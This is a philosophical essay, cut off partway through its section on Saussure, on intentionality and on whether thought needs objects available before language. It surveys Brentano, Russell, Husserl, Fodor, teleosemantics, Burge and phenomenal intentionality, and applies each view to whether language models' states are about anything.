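# Whether Thought Needs Objects Given Before Language, and What That Means for Machines That Use Language

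## What it is for a thought to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has this property, though the city itself does not. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) traces the word to the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, which medieval philosophers adapted and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived in the nineteenth century. An intention to telephone someone is about something, but so are a hope, a fear, a road map and a novel, so intentionality has no special link with acting on purpose. Philosophers disagree about where this property comes from. Some hold that people must be aware of objects before they can learn to talk about them, others that people come to have determinate objects of thought only by learning to talk. The dispute predates computers, but it now bears on whether programs that produce fluent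 language have thoughts about anything.

Suppose Nadia, in Paris, has arranged for her friend Tomas to call her from Lisbon at six. At twenty past six the phone has not rung, and she thinks that Tomas is late. Her thought is about Tomas, and philosophers call this relation between the thought and the man reference. The content of the thought is what she takes to be true, that Tomas is late. Content determines the thought's correctness conditions, which are the circumstances in which it would be right. Her thought is right if the agreed time has passed without a call, and wrong otherwise. But Tomas promised to call at six by his own clock, and Nadia has forgotten that Lisbon is an hour behind Paris. So he is not late, and she could not discover this by examining her thought.

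A thought's content is different from its reference. Suppose that Tomas also writes a newspaper column under a false name, and that Nadia reads it. She thinks that Tomas is late without thinking that the columnist is late, although they are the same man. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives the usual conclusion that content is more than reference and determines it. Two thoughts can therefore have the same reference but different contents, while thoughts with the same content must have the same reference. The same distinction applies to general words. "Renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart) are true of exactly the same animals, yet calling Dolly the sheep a renate is not the same claim as calling her a cordate. Most philosophers accept this distinction, though some who follow the linguist Noam Chomsky deny that words have reference at all.

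Nadia can think of Tomas when he is more than a thousand kilometres away, even if she has never met him. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a woman called Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, though she has never seen him in person. Her belief is a state of Ava, yet it would not be that belief if it did not concern Jospin. A thought can also be about someone who does not exist, as when a child lying awake on Christmas Eve thinks that Santa Claus is late. Dennett and Haugeland deny that such a thought is about an idea in the child's head, because believing that an idea exists is quite different from believing in the thing. Adults who no longer believe in Santa Claus still agree that children have the idea of him. Nor does the child think that the idea is late. Ordinary relations, such as sitting next to someone, are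 different. If Nadia sits next to a man, that man must exist, and she sits next to him however anyone describes him. Brentano made the possibility that a thought's object does not exist central to his account of the mind, and any theory of intentionality has to explain it.

A theory must also explain error. Smoke indicates fire but cannot be mistaken about it, whereas a person can shout "fire" when nothing is burning. This is a problem for theories that explain aboutness by reliable causes alone. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose neural state is usually caused by a fly but occasionally by a bee. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. Similarly, Nadia's thought that a friend is late is sometimes caused by a late friend and sometimes by a forgotten time difference.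 If only causes mattered, her thought would mean "either Tomas is late or I have forgotten the time difference", and this evening she would be right. But she is wrong, so something other than the list of causes must determine what she thinks.

### Cause, justification and content

Philosophers often confuse three questions about a thought like Nadia's: what caused it, what justifies it, and what fixes its content. Its causes include the phone's silence, her glance at the clock and perhaps a bad day that left her impatient. Its justification is the arrangement she remembers, which she could cite if asked why she thinks Tomas is late. The causes and the justification can each change while the content stays the same. If a blow to the head had caused the same thought, she would have had no reason for it, but it would still have been true only if Tomas was late. If his sister now wrote to complain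 that he never rings on time, Nadia would have another reason to think the same thing.

The distinction matters because an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. Showing that a belief arose from seeing an object identifies a cause of the belief. It does not show that the seeing gave the believer a reason, or even that the belief is about the object. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a paper on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, illustrates the second point. Davidson held that in the most basic cases beliefs are about the objects and events that cause them. But every belief has many causes. When Nadia believes that there is a clock on the wall, the causes include the clock, the light that travels from it and the activity of her retina, but her belief is not about her retina. Even a complete causal history would not settle which of these causes the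 belief is about. Davidson proposed that the believer and an interpreter triangulate, and that the relevant cause is the one they both respond to.

Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or a mental state its content. Speaks lists several candidate answers for mental states. A state might have the content that Tomas is late because his being late would cause it under ideal conditions, because the two occurred together while the thinker was learning, or because the state's biological function is to be present when he is late. The candidates explain mistakes differently, as the result of non-ideal conditions on the first view and as malfunctions on the third.

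But justification cannot be set aside, because some philosophers hold that a state has no content if it could never serve as a reason for anything or need a reason itself. On their view, the questions about content and justification have a joint answer. That is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

### Original and derived intentionality

A blue strip on a map of Lisbon stands for the river Tagus because people drew, printed and read it that way. The map has derived intentionality, meaning that its aboutness comes from the people who made, use or interpret it. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* applies the distinction to books, whose sentences have meaning although books have no minds. Speaks points out that the distinction lets a follower of Brentano still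 claim that intentionality belongs only to minds, despite obvious counterexamples such as maps and fuel gauges. But someone who takes this view must then explain the meaning of words by the contents of minds. The best-known attempt starts from what a speaker intends a hearer to believe. Critics reply that people also use words in private thought, without a hearer in mind, and sometimes hold ordinary conversations without the required intentions.

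Dennett and Haugeland use a vending machine to illustrate derived intentionality. A machine built for American quarters enters a certain internal state when it accepts one. A metal slug of the right kind produces the same state, and the owners call that a mistake. For some years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, so standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If the machine is moved to Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The machine itself is unchanged, but what counts as correct depends on what its owners want from it.

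Many people think that every artefact gets its aboutness in this way. On their view, a computer that answers questions from an encyclopedia is still a tool, however much it seems like a conversational partner. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme rather than an argument. Dennett develops the objection in *True Believers* with the example of a thermostat. One might describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states could concern water as well as they concern heat. Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. With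 each addition, fewer interpretations of its inner states fit what it does, until in practice the only one left is that they concern heat and this particular room. Dennett finds no point at which a mere device turns into something that really represents the world, and he thinks that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though very greatly.

Dennett's argument makes it hard to insist that artefacts can have only borrowed aboutness just because they are artefacts. It is weaker as an argument against original intentionality. Dennett accepts that the connections dictate a single interpretation only in practice, never in principle, so a defender of the distinction between original and borrowed intentionality can say that something else about people settles the interpretation in principle. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to a different paper of his, argues that Dennett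 has not shown that human thoughts lack original content or that the distinction is empty.

### Objects before words, or words before objects

On one picture, thought designates objects that are already available to the thinker. Nadia has seen Tomas and can recognise and remember him, as she could have done with someone familiar before she learned to speak. His name is then a label for a man she can already pick out, and the sentence "Tomas is late" conveys to others a thought she would have had anyway. This picture fits what Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, calls the communicative conception of language, on which language only carries thoughts into and out of the central system that does the thinking.

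On the rival view, thinkers have no determinate objects to think about until they have language. The view is appealing for a thought such as that Tomas is late for a call. He can be late only if the call has a set time, and setting one takes promises, some way of telling the time and a practice of holding people to what they promised. An animal might well miss Tomas, but it is much harder to see how it could think he was twenty minutes late. Some defenders of this view extend the point to Tomas himself. They hold that to think of one particular man, the same one who left last week and is now in Lisbon, a thinker must be able to use names and phrases like "the same man" in a community where other speakers can correct her.

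A third position combines the two: perception and memory put a creature in touch with particular things, and language lets it think about those things in general terms, draw finer distinctions and answer for mistakes. Dennett gives a small example of what language adds. A customer orders baked beans, and when the waiter asks how many, he has to commit himself to something more exact than he ever wanted. Conversation likewise forces people to put their convictions into words that are more exact than the convictions were. Nadia may have felt only a vague unease about the phone until someone asked her what was wrong. Dennett warns that anyone who looks only at the results of this pressure will be inclined to think that all beliefs are like sentences stored in the head. This warning counts against the view that language comes first.

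According to the strong dependence claim, all thought needs language, so a creature without language has no contentful states and nothing that could be right or wrong about anything. Davidson wrote that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another. This sounds like the strong claim, though some readers think he meant only that nobody could confirm that a creature thinks if it doesn't interpret speech. According to weak dependence claims, only some kinds of thought need language. A creature without language might have contentful states but no concepts. Or it might lack general thoughts, such as the thought that people who travel are often late, or self-critical ones, such as Nadia's thought that she might have the time difference wrong.

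Carruthers dismisses as too strong the claim that thought is conceptually impossible without language, and also dismisses the claim that language is in fact the medium of all human conceptual thinking. *No conceptual thought without language* (2003), a brief reply, grants that creatures without language certainly think, but doubts that they think conceptually once it is clear what "conceptual" means. The answer depends largely on what having a concept requires. If having the concept of lateness means reacting the same way to each late arrival, a dog that grows restless when its owner is not home by the usual hour may have it. If it means understanding that nobody can be both late and early for the same appointment, the dog probably does not.

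The strong claim is also much easier to refute. A single infant or animal with a state that can be wrong about something would refute it without refuting any of the weak claims. All these claims make language necessary for thought, or for some kind of thought, but none makes it sufficient. A program could use language flawlessly and still have no thoughts, if thinking requires something more. Those who hold that thought designates objects already available will want to know which objects were ever available to the program, and that depends partly on how people build it.

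### How language models are built and trained

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Such a network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. As Millière and Buckner explain, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might follow, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "Tomas promised to ring at six and it is twenty past, so he is", it might give the highest probability to "late". During pretraining, developers run the model over a collection of text and code that often contains trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. To write, the model adds a probable token to the text and repeats the calculation. Nearly all current models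 use a design called the transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer using other tokens, so that the numbers for "he" come to depend on "Tomas".

Pretraining alone yields a program that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers train it further on prompts paired with suitable answers, and then on people's rankings of alternative answers, which favour responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn, in a separate stage, to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often reward them for solving tasks whose answers a program can check. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the pretraining objective that such a system only predicts tokens, because the later stages train it for other things and a training objective does not fully describe what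 the trained system does. Systems also differ in what they receive and what they can affect. A text-only model has learned only from text, which raises the grounding problem, the question of how symbols could connect with anything besides more symbols. An image-and-text model also converts pictures into numbers that it processes along with the tokens, so its input could include a photograph of Tomas. A tool-using system joins a language model to other programs, such as search engines and databases. If Nadia asked such a system whether Tomas was late, it could look up the time in Lisbon.

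## The view that thought designates objects available before language

Philosophers who put objects before words disagree about what makes an object available to a thinker. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Franz Brentano, Bertrand Russell and Edmund Husserl appealed to what is present to the mind. From the 1970s, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed to relations a scientist could study, such as what causes a brain state and why natural selection kept it. A more recent group appeals to what it is like to have an experience. These philosophers also disagree about which objects come first. On Russell's account, for example, Nadia has never been directly aware of Tomas, however often she has met him.

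### Presence to the mind

To separate psychology from physics, Brentano proposed in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that every mental phenomenon has an object. Someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who feels hatred hates something. A colour or a sound has no object in this way. Nothing in the proposal concerns language. When a dog hears a whistle, the hearing is a mental act and the sound is its object, whether or not the dog has a word for it.

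In the 1874 book, these objects exist only in mental acts. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that later philosophers misread Brentano as solving a puzzle about how people can think of unicorns. On Crane's reading, Brentano held that science studies only appearances, that an unknown reality causes them, and that Paris as an object of thought is an appearance just as Pegasus is. Part of the background was Aristotle's account of perception, in which an eye that sees something blue takes on the blueness without the matter. Objects are then available before language because every mental act includes its own object. The problem is that on this view Nadia is thinking about an appearance, but the person who has not rung is a man in Lisbon.

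By 1911 Brentano had decided that people think about things rather than appearances, so he had to explain how someone can think of a centaur when there are no centaurs. He suggested that thinking might only resemble a relation, but Crane complains that this draws attention to the difficulty without explaining it. Among Brentano's students, Kasimir Twardowski distinguished a thought's content, which is in the mind, from the object it concerns. Alexius Meinong admitted objects that do not exist, including impossible ones. Husserl held that a thought of a centaur has a content but no object at all. His answer is the most economical account of a child's thought that Santa Claus is late, since it does not require a Santa Claus of any kind. But it is awkward for the view that objects come first, because if a thought can be about something when nothing is there, its being about something cannot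 simply consist in an object's being present.

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell defines acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, without inference or knowledge of truths about it. Someone looking at a brown table is acquainted with its colour. Learning that the brown is rather dark teaches her a truth about the colour but does not make her know the colour itself any better. Russell thought that people are acquainted with their present and remembered sensations, their own thoughts and feelings, probably themselves, and universals such as whiteness and brotherhood. He excluded physical objects and other people's minds. In his view, we know the table only by description, as the physical object that causes certain sensations.

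Russell's central principle is that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with every part of it. He argued that nobody can judge or suppose anything without knowing what the judgement is about, and that a word with no meaning attached would be mere noise. He used descriptions to explain how people can think about the dead and the distant, which the principle seems to rule out. Bismarck, if he was acquainted with himself, could use the name "Bismarck" to stand directly for its bearer. A friend had to think of him through a remembered face and voice, and a later reader through something like "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". All these descriptions fit one man, so people who think of him differently can still discuss him. Russell added that a description must lead back at some point to a particular thing with which the thinker is acquainted, often testimony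 she has heard or read. "The most long-lived of men" consists only of universals, so although it fits somebody, nobody can learn anything more about him from it.

On this view, the objects available to Nadia before language are a remembered voice and face, her own impatience, and universals such as lateness, if she can be aware of lateness without learning to tell the time. She thinks of Tomas as whoever is connected with the voice and the face. These are surprisingly few objects for a theory on which names label things the speaker is already aware of.

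Even if Russell is right that a thinker must know what she is thinking about, it doesn't follow that she must be directly aware of it, or of the parts of a description of it. Nadia can recognise Tomas's voice and find him in a crowd, and perhaps she needs only those abilities to know whom she means. Nor is it clear that awareness of a colour could give the word "brown" its meaning. The shade in front of her is also dark, warm and a colour, and something has to determine which of these she is naming. Wittgenstein later pressed this difficulty, and Sellars denied that awareness without learned concepts could give words their meaning at all. Russell claimed only that acquaintance is logically independent of knowing truths, and thought it rash to assume that people ever have acquaintance with a thing without knowing some truth about it.

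Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) starts from thoughts whose objects are absent. Kidd (2017), in *Re-examining Husserl's Non-Conceptualism in the Logical Investigations*, gives the example of someone who reads in a newspaper that the cherry trees in Central Park are in bloom. Husserl calls her belief empty because the trees it is about are not present to her. When she goes to the park and sees them, she has an experience he calls fulfilment, which he analyses into the empty belief, the perception, and a recognition that what she sees is what she had believed. On his account, every mental act has a "matter", which fixes what it is about and as what, and a "quality", which makes it a belief, a wish or a question. In fulfilment the belief and the perception have the same type of matter, so seeing the trees makes them present to her without changing what she had meant. Husserl treats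 words in the same way. According to *Presence and Absence in Expression*, the act that gives a word its meaning is always empty of perceptual content, and stays the same when a matching perception joins it.

In *Fulfilment*, Benoist explains why Husserl rejected the ideas that an empty thought is an expectation and that fulfilment is the relief of getting what one expected. When furniture hides part of a patterned carpet, the visible lines seem to continue underneath, but nobody expects anything to happen. And someone could feel relief when nothing in the world matched the thought. Fulfilment depends on what the thinker meant. If she thinks she is seeing a blackbird, seeing one of any size fulfils the thought, because she meant nothing about size. A thought also determines in advance which perceptions would conflict with it. If Nadia rang Tomas on video and saw a clock behind him showing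 twenty past five, what she saw would conflict with her thought that he was late.

Husserl comes closer than Russell to the ordinary picture, since he holds that a person perceives the tree itself. On Kidd's reading, Husserl thinks a perception already presents the tree as having certain properties, though not in the form of a sentence. A judgement takes over this whole content and gives it a grammatical role, such as subject. On this reading, language adds structure to objects that perception has already supplied. Other commentators read the same book differently, or find it inconsistent about whether perceptual content is conceptual. Husserl also revised the theory in 1913 and 1914, and Byrne finds that he came to treat communication between people as a condition of meaning anything in language. This is a considerable concession, but it concerns linguistic meaning and does not change his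 account of perception.

Fulfilment explains how a thought that already has content can meet its object, but not where that content came from, because the thinker can recognise the trees as the ones she meant only if she already meant them.

### Fodor on learning a first word

In *The Language of Thought* (1975) Fodor argued that nobody could learn a word without already being able to represent what it stands for. Take a child learning the word "late". To learn it she must find out which things it is true of. Fodor thought that the only serious account of such learning was that the child forms hypotheses and tests them against what she hears. The correct hypothesis would have the form:

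"x is late" is true if and only if x is G,

where G is an expression that applies to exactly the late things. To frame this hypothesis the child needs G, or something equivalent. She can't have it in the language she is learning, and if she had learned it as part of some earlier language, the same problem would arise for that one. So there must be a system of representation that nobody learns, which Fodor called the language of thought. It also follows that a first language cannot let a child think anything she had no means of representing before, although it may help her to remember it, abbreviate it and tell other people.

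This is the boldest form of the claim that thought comes before words. "Late" might reduce to simpler ideas such as being after an agreed time, but Fodor came to think that few words have definitions. The notorious consequence is that even "carburettor" needs an unlearned counterpart. Critics have mostly taken this as a sign that a premise is false, usually the one about hypotheses. A child might come to use "late" properly through imitation and correction, much as she learns to ride a bicycle, without ever framing a rule. A defender can reply that correction would be useless unless something in the child already responded to what late arrivals have in common. That seems right, but responding to a difference may not amount to representing it, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. In *LOT 2* (2008) Fodor allowed that people might acquire new concepts by some process that isn't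 learning.

Another objection is that if understanding a language takes a prior language, then understanding the language of thought must take another. Fodor answered by comparing the mind to a computer. A computer translates a programmer's instructions into machine code, but it does not translate the machine code, because it is built so that the code directly controls what it does. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why an inner symbol is about lateness rather than something else. To explain that, Fodor needed a relation between symbols and the world that did not depend on anyone interpreting the symbols.

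### The frog and the bee

Causation looks like a promising candidate for the relation between a thought and its object. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that a photograph of one identical twin resembles both equally, yet it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. The difficulty is explaining error. A frog sometimes shoots out its tongue at a bee, and the bee causes this response even though the frog has mistaken it for something else.

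Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) shows how hard it is to count the bee as a mistake. A state carries the information that p, on his definition, only if the probability of p given the state is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. Suppose that flies cause 97 in every 100 occurrences of the frog's state and bees cause the other three. Then

P(fly | state) = 0.97 and P(fly or bee | state) = 1.

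So the state carries the information that a fly or a bee is present, which is true every time, and not the information that a fly is present. If the threshold is lowered to 0.95, "fly" meets it too, but "fly or bee" still exceeds it by more. Other theorists require only that the state make something more probable than it was before. By that standard the frog's state also carries information about bees, because bees are presumably fewer than three in a hundred of the things that pass a frog.

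Dretske tried to solve this by looking at how the state acquired its role. During a learning period, the state carries the information that a fly is present, perhaps because only flies are around, and this becomes its content. If a bee later triggers the state, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Fodor objected that a bee would also have triggered the state during the learning period if one had flown past, so even then the state carried only the information that a fly or a bee was present. It is also hard to say when learning ends, and frogs have no learning period if their fly detectors already work when they hatch.

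In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor tried to explain what a thought is about without appealing to its history. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate his proposal with zebras, which cause people to think "zebra", as do mules painted with stripes. If zebras stopped causing the thought, the painted mules would stop too, but if people learned to see through the paint, zebras would still cause it. Because the mules' effect depends on the zebras' and not the reverse, the thought is about zebras and the mules cause errors. The same test seems to give the right result for the frog, as long as bees fool it only by looking like flies. But the frog's state could also be about small, dark, moving things. A frog that stopped responding to such things would no longer respond to flies or bees, whereas one that somehow learned to ignore only flies would still respond to other moving specks. By Fodor's test,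 then, the state is about small, dark, moving things, and the frog makes no error when it responds to a bee.

A defender could accept this for frogs, which may have no thoughts about flies as such, but people are a harder case. One natural explanation of why painted mules cause people to say "zebra" only because zebras do is that speakers intend to apply the word to zebras and would withdraw it if they discovered the trick. But that intention already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor replied that only the dependence matters, whatever produces it. This avoids the circle but leaves a rather remarkable pattern of causes unexplained.

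Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) also appeals to history, specifically that of natural selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that cannot pump is defective even if it thumps. A function can go unperformed most of the time, since nearly all sperm fail to fertilize an egg. To find the content of the frog's state, Millikan asks what had to be true for the systems that respond to it to do their job. The tongue strikes it triggered helped the frog's ancestors only by catching food, so the state means roughly that food is there, even in a pond where most specks are inedible.

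Karen Neander, who also defends this approach, known as teleosemantics, asks what the state has the function of responding to. Goldstein and Levinstein report her view of toads, whose perceptual states fire at small, dark, moving objects. Selection kept these states because they helped toads catch flies, but Neander holds that they represent small, dark, moving objects, not flies. The two accounts disagree about a lead pellet rolled past a toad. Millikan thinks the toad misrepresents the pellet as food, while Neander thinks it sees the pellet correctly but responds unwisely. Millière and Buckner treat the two kinds of failure as compatible, one a malfunction in gathering information and the other a malfunction in using it.

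Fodor thought that this disagreement exposed a basic flaw. Where almost every moving speck is an edible fly, selection favors catching them however one describes the frog's target, so it cannot settle which description is right. The objection has force against anyone who wants the frog to have a thought that translates neatly into English, but less against the claim that a creature without language can be wrong. If a scientist triggered the frog's state with an electrode in a dark, empty tank, the state would be wrong on every reading, because there would be no fly, food or speck. A philosopher who thinks that language supplies determinate objects can still reply that "fly, food or speck" is the sort of vagueness they had in mind.

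Nadia's thought that Tomas is late needs further explanation, since natural selection never had a chance to favour a state with that meaning. Millikan compares such cases to a chameleon's skin. The mechanism that changes the skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so a particular pattern can have the function of matching a surface on which no chameleon has ever sat. In the same way, evolved mechanisms for learning and thinking could give new states new functions. But the states of a creature with no history would have no functions. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. Millikan accepted her theory's implication that the copy would have no thoughts. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, because the copy would walk, talk and presumably feel exactly as Davidson did.

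### Burge on perception

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), defends the priority of perception but rejects the attempt to reduce its content to causes and functions. His evidence is perceptual constancy. The size of the image that a man casts on the eye depends roughly on his height divided by his distance. A man 1.8 metres tall gives a ratio of 0.6 at three metres and 0.3 at six, yet he doesn't seem to shrink. A child 0.9 metres tall at three metres also gives 0.3, but looks much smaller than the man. The visual system uses other cues, such as the slightly different views from the two eyes, to arrive at a size for the object itself. For Burge, this distinguishes perceiving from merely reacting to stimulation. A perceptual state tracks a feature of something in the environment while the input from it changes, and is inaccurate when the cues mislead.

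Many philosophers, including P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and Davidson, had set a higher standard for representing objects. In different ways, they required a thinker to have some grasp of what makes something an object, such as when it counts as the same one again or how things might differ from the way they seem. Burge replies that this confuses representing a body with understanding what bodies are. Vision scientists explain what animals see, and the illusions they suffer, without assuming that the animals have any such understanding. On Burge's account, a perception picks out a particular thing and attributes something to it, a little like the phrase "that round body", but it has no sentence structure and requires no concepts.

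He also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. An animal that flees from ten harmless shadows for every hawk may live longer than a calmer one, even though its alarm is usually wrong. If evolutionary usefulness fixed content, we would be tempted to say the alarm means only that there might be a hawk, and then it would hardly ever be wrong. This is a problem for the simpler versions of teleosemantics, though perhaps not for Millikan's, which allows a state to fail most of the time.

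Burge's argument relies heavily on current vision science. Someone who thinks that correctness requires a practice of correcting people can accept every experiment on constancy and still say that the standard of accuracy belongs to the scientist, who knows how big the object is. Burge would answer that the explanations fail without the notion of accuracy, and he seems to have the better case here, because an illusion of size is hard even to describe without saying that something looks bigger than it is. But seeing a body of a certain size is still far from thinking of a particular man as the same one who left last week.

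### Phenomenal intentionality

Suppose that a brain in a vat, stimulated by a computer, has an experience exactly like Nadia's as she looks at the clock on her wall. Terence Horgan and John Tienson used duplicates of this kind in "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002) to argue that some content comes from experience alone. It seems to both Nadia and the brain that there is a round object with hands on a wall some way off. The same arrangement of objects would make either experience accurate, but only Nadia's is accurate, because only she has a clock in front of her. If both take their experiences at face value, the beliefs they form also share a content. Their causal histories and surroundings have almost nothing in common, so this shared content must come from what the experiences are like.

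Horgan and Tienson do not claim that all content comes this way. The brain in the vat may have a thought it would express as "Tomas is late", but it has never dealt with Tomas and so isn't thinking about him. It does share with its normal counterpart a thought of someone with a certain voice and face who has not rung. The argument gives people who deny that the brain is thinking about round objects at all no reason to change their minds. Someone who believes that thinking about objects requires causal links to the world will say that the brain merely has experiences that would be about round objects in a normal person. At this point each side relies on a judgement that the other does not share.

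Angela Mendelovici offers a different kind of argument in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). If experiences represented whatever they reliably track, an experience of blue would represent a complicated tendency of surfaces to reflect light. But people seem to see a simple quality spread over the surface, and nobody could discover the facts about reflectance by attending to that quality. She concludes that theories based on tracking give experiences the wrong contents. A defender of tracking can reply that an experience might represent reflectance without revealing what reflectance is, just as people thought about water long before they knew its chemistry.

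Ordinary thoughts pose the serious problem for this view. When Nadia thinks that Tomas is late, she may picture a silent phone, have a few words in her head and feel some irritation. She might have the same experiences when she thinks that the phone is broken. Thinking that Dolly is a renate probably feels no different from thinking that she is a cordate, apart from the sound of the words. While asleep, Nadia still believes that Lisbon is in Portugal, though the belief feels like nothing.

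Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking has a felt character of its own, beyond images and inner speech. When two people hear the same spoken French sentence, the one who understands French has a different experience from the one who doesn't. A reader can take "visiting friends can be tiresome" in two ways and notice the change when switching between them. These cases make it plausible that understanding feels like something. They don't show that every difference in what a person understands comes with a difference in feeling, which the theory requires if felt character is to fix the contents of all thoughts.

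For this reason, other philosophers hold that experience fixes only some contents. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), holds that conscious experiences have content in their own right, while unconscious states have whatever content an ideal interpreter would consciously assign to them. Mendelovici accepts that most thoughts have very thin felt contents. A thinker gives them richer contents by taking herself to mean more, as when she is disposed to accept that by "late" she means "after the agreed time". Both proposals avoid the objection, but they concede a lot. If the content of most thoughts depends on how someone would interpret them or spell them out, and people usually spell things out in words, then language may fix much of the content that experience was supposed to fix.

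### What a language-using system would need

Russell's principle would be nearly impossible for a text-only language model to satisfy. He allowed that one can think of Julius Caesar merely as the man whose name was "Julius Caesar", provided one is acquainted with the name as a noise or a shape. A model trained on text could at best have descriptions of this sort for everything. It would still have to be aware of the name and know what it is for a man to have one. Attaching a camera would give the model colours and shapes as further input, but would not make it aware of them.

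On Husserl's account, the system would need to have thoughts about absent things, have perceptions that could fulfil or contradict those thoughts, and recognise the thing it perceives as the thing it had meant. An image-and-text model can match a newspaper report about cherry trees with a photograph of them. This matching is at most a beginning, because a system can match two items without either being about anything for it.

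Fodor argued that a learner cannot come to mean something by a word without first representing what it stands for. But a network starts its training with more or less random weights and no concepts that anyone put there. So either a trained model does not mean anything by "late", or Fodor's claim is false. His followers could choose the first option. They could also treat training as one of the ways of acquiring a concept that he later allowed, in which case his argument no longer counts against the model.

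Causal and informational theories require some inner state of the system to depend on things in the world in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the connection can be indirect, since cats cause people to write about cats and the writing affects the model. They borrow an example from Dennis Stampe, an early defender of causal theories. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both. But the frog's problem is worse with text. If English speakers began to use "cat" for dogs, a state that responded to the word would still respond to it and lose its link to cats. By Fodor's test, that state is about the word. A state could be about cats only if it did not depend on any particular wording, and researchers would have to look inside the model to check whether it does.

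Millikan's theory requires a history in which states survived because of what they did. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides one, since the algorithm keeps changes to the weights that reduce error. They think it doesn't matter that these changes, unlike mutations, are not random. It is harder to say what the states are for. Millière and Buckner note that predicting the next token looks like a purely linguistic function, though later training that rewards factual accuracy might select for states that track the world. On Burge's view, a text-only model would lack perception altogether, but a robot that could see a box as the same size up close and from across a room would have the beginnings of perception, even without language.

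If phenomenal intentionality is the source of all other content, the system would need to have experiences. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an artificial system could have the relevant properties. A system without experiences might still discuss Tomas's lateness more sensibly than Nadia does. But on Kriegel's view, its states would be about Tomas only in the way that the blue strip on the map is about the Tagus, because a conscious interpreter would take them that way.

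## The view that language divides up an undivided experience

When Nadia looks up from her phone, she sees a clock, a wall and a window. On one view of the mind, her experience originally arrived as a continuous flow without separate things in it, and she can think about a clock or a wall only because she has learned to divide that flow. The best-known versions of this view come from the American philosopher and psychologist William James, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. They disagree about what is divided and what divides it, and only Saussure and Whorf give the main role to language.

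### James on attention

James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a baby who receives sensations from eyes, ears, nose, skin and entrails together feels them as "one great blooming, buzzing confusion". He was illustrating a general law that impressions which reach a mind together fuse into a single object if that mind has never had them separately. Contrast then separates them. James quotes an example from the English philosopher James Martineau. Someone who sees a red ivory ball for the first time does not notice its colour as a separate feature. The colour stands out when a white ball replaces the red one, and the shape stands out when an egg replaces the white ball. Martineau thought that whole objects first stand out from a scene in much the same way, by appearing or changing against a still background.

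None of this requires words, since an animal could notice that the second ball differed from the first. Shortly before the remark about the baby, James says that experience presents "concreted objects" from the start, though they shade into their surroundings. Elsewhere in the book he says that consciousness is of many objects and relations from the day of birth. These statements are hard to reconcile with the baby's confusion. Perhaps he meant that the baby has objects before it but has not yet singled any of them out.

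*Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911), published after James's death, gives the order of events more clearly. Perception is continuous, and each part runs into its neighbours, whereas a concept means only one thing. Attention carves objects out of the flow, such as constellations in the sky, or a beach, a sea and a cliff on the earth. People then name these objects and can identify them again. James notes that his account contradicts Immanuel Kant's. Kant thought that sensations arrive disconnected and the understanding has to join them, while James thought that they arrive joined and thinking separates them.

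James also warned against supposing that the parts were in the earlier experience all along. A cook who learns to taste the fennel in a soup may conclude that she had always tasted it without noticing. He would say that her earlier experience was undivided, and that she now has a new thought about the same soup.

### Saussure on words without prior ideas

Saussure went further than James and held that nothing is distinct before language. His *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) objects to treating a language as a list of names for things, because this assumes that people have ready-made ideas before they have words. Apart from words, he says, thought is "only a shapeless and indistinct mass". Others compiled the book from lectures and notes after his death, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports some controversy about whether it reflects his intentions.

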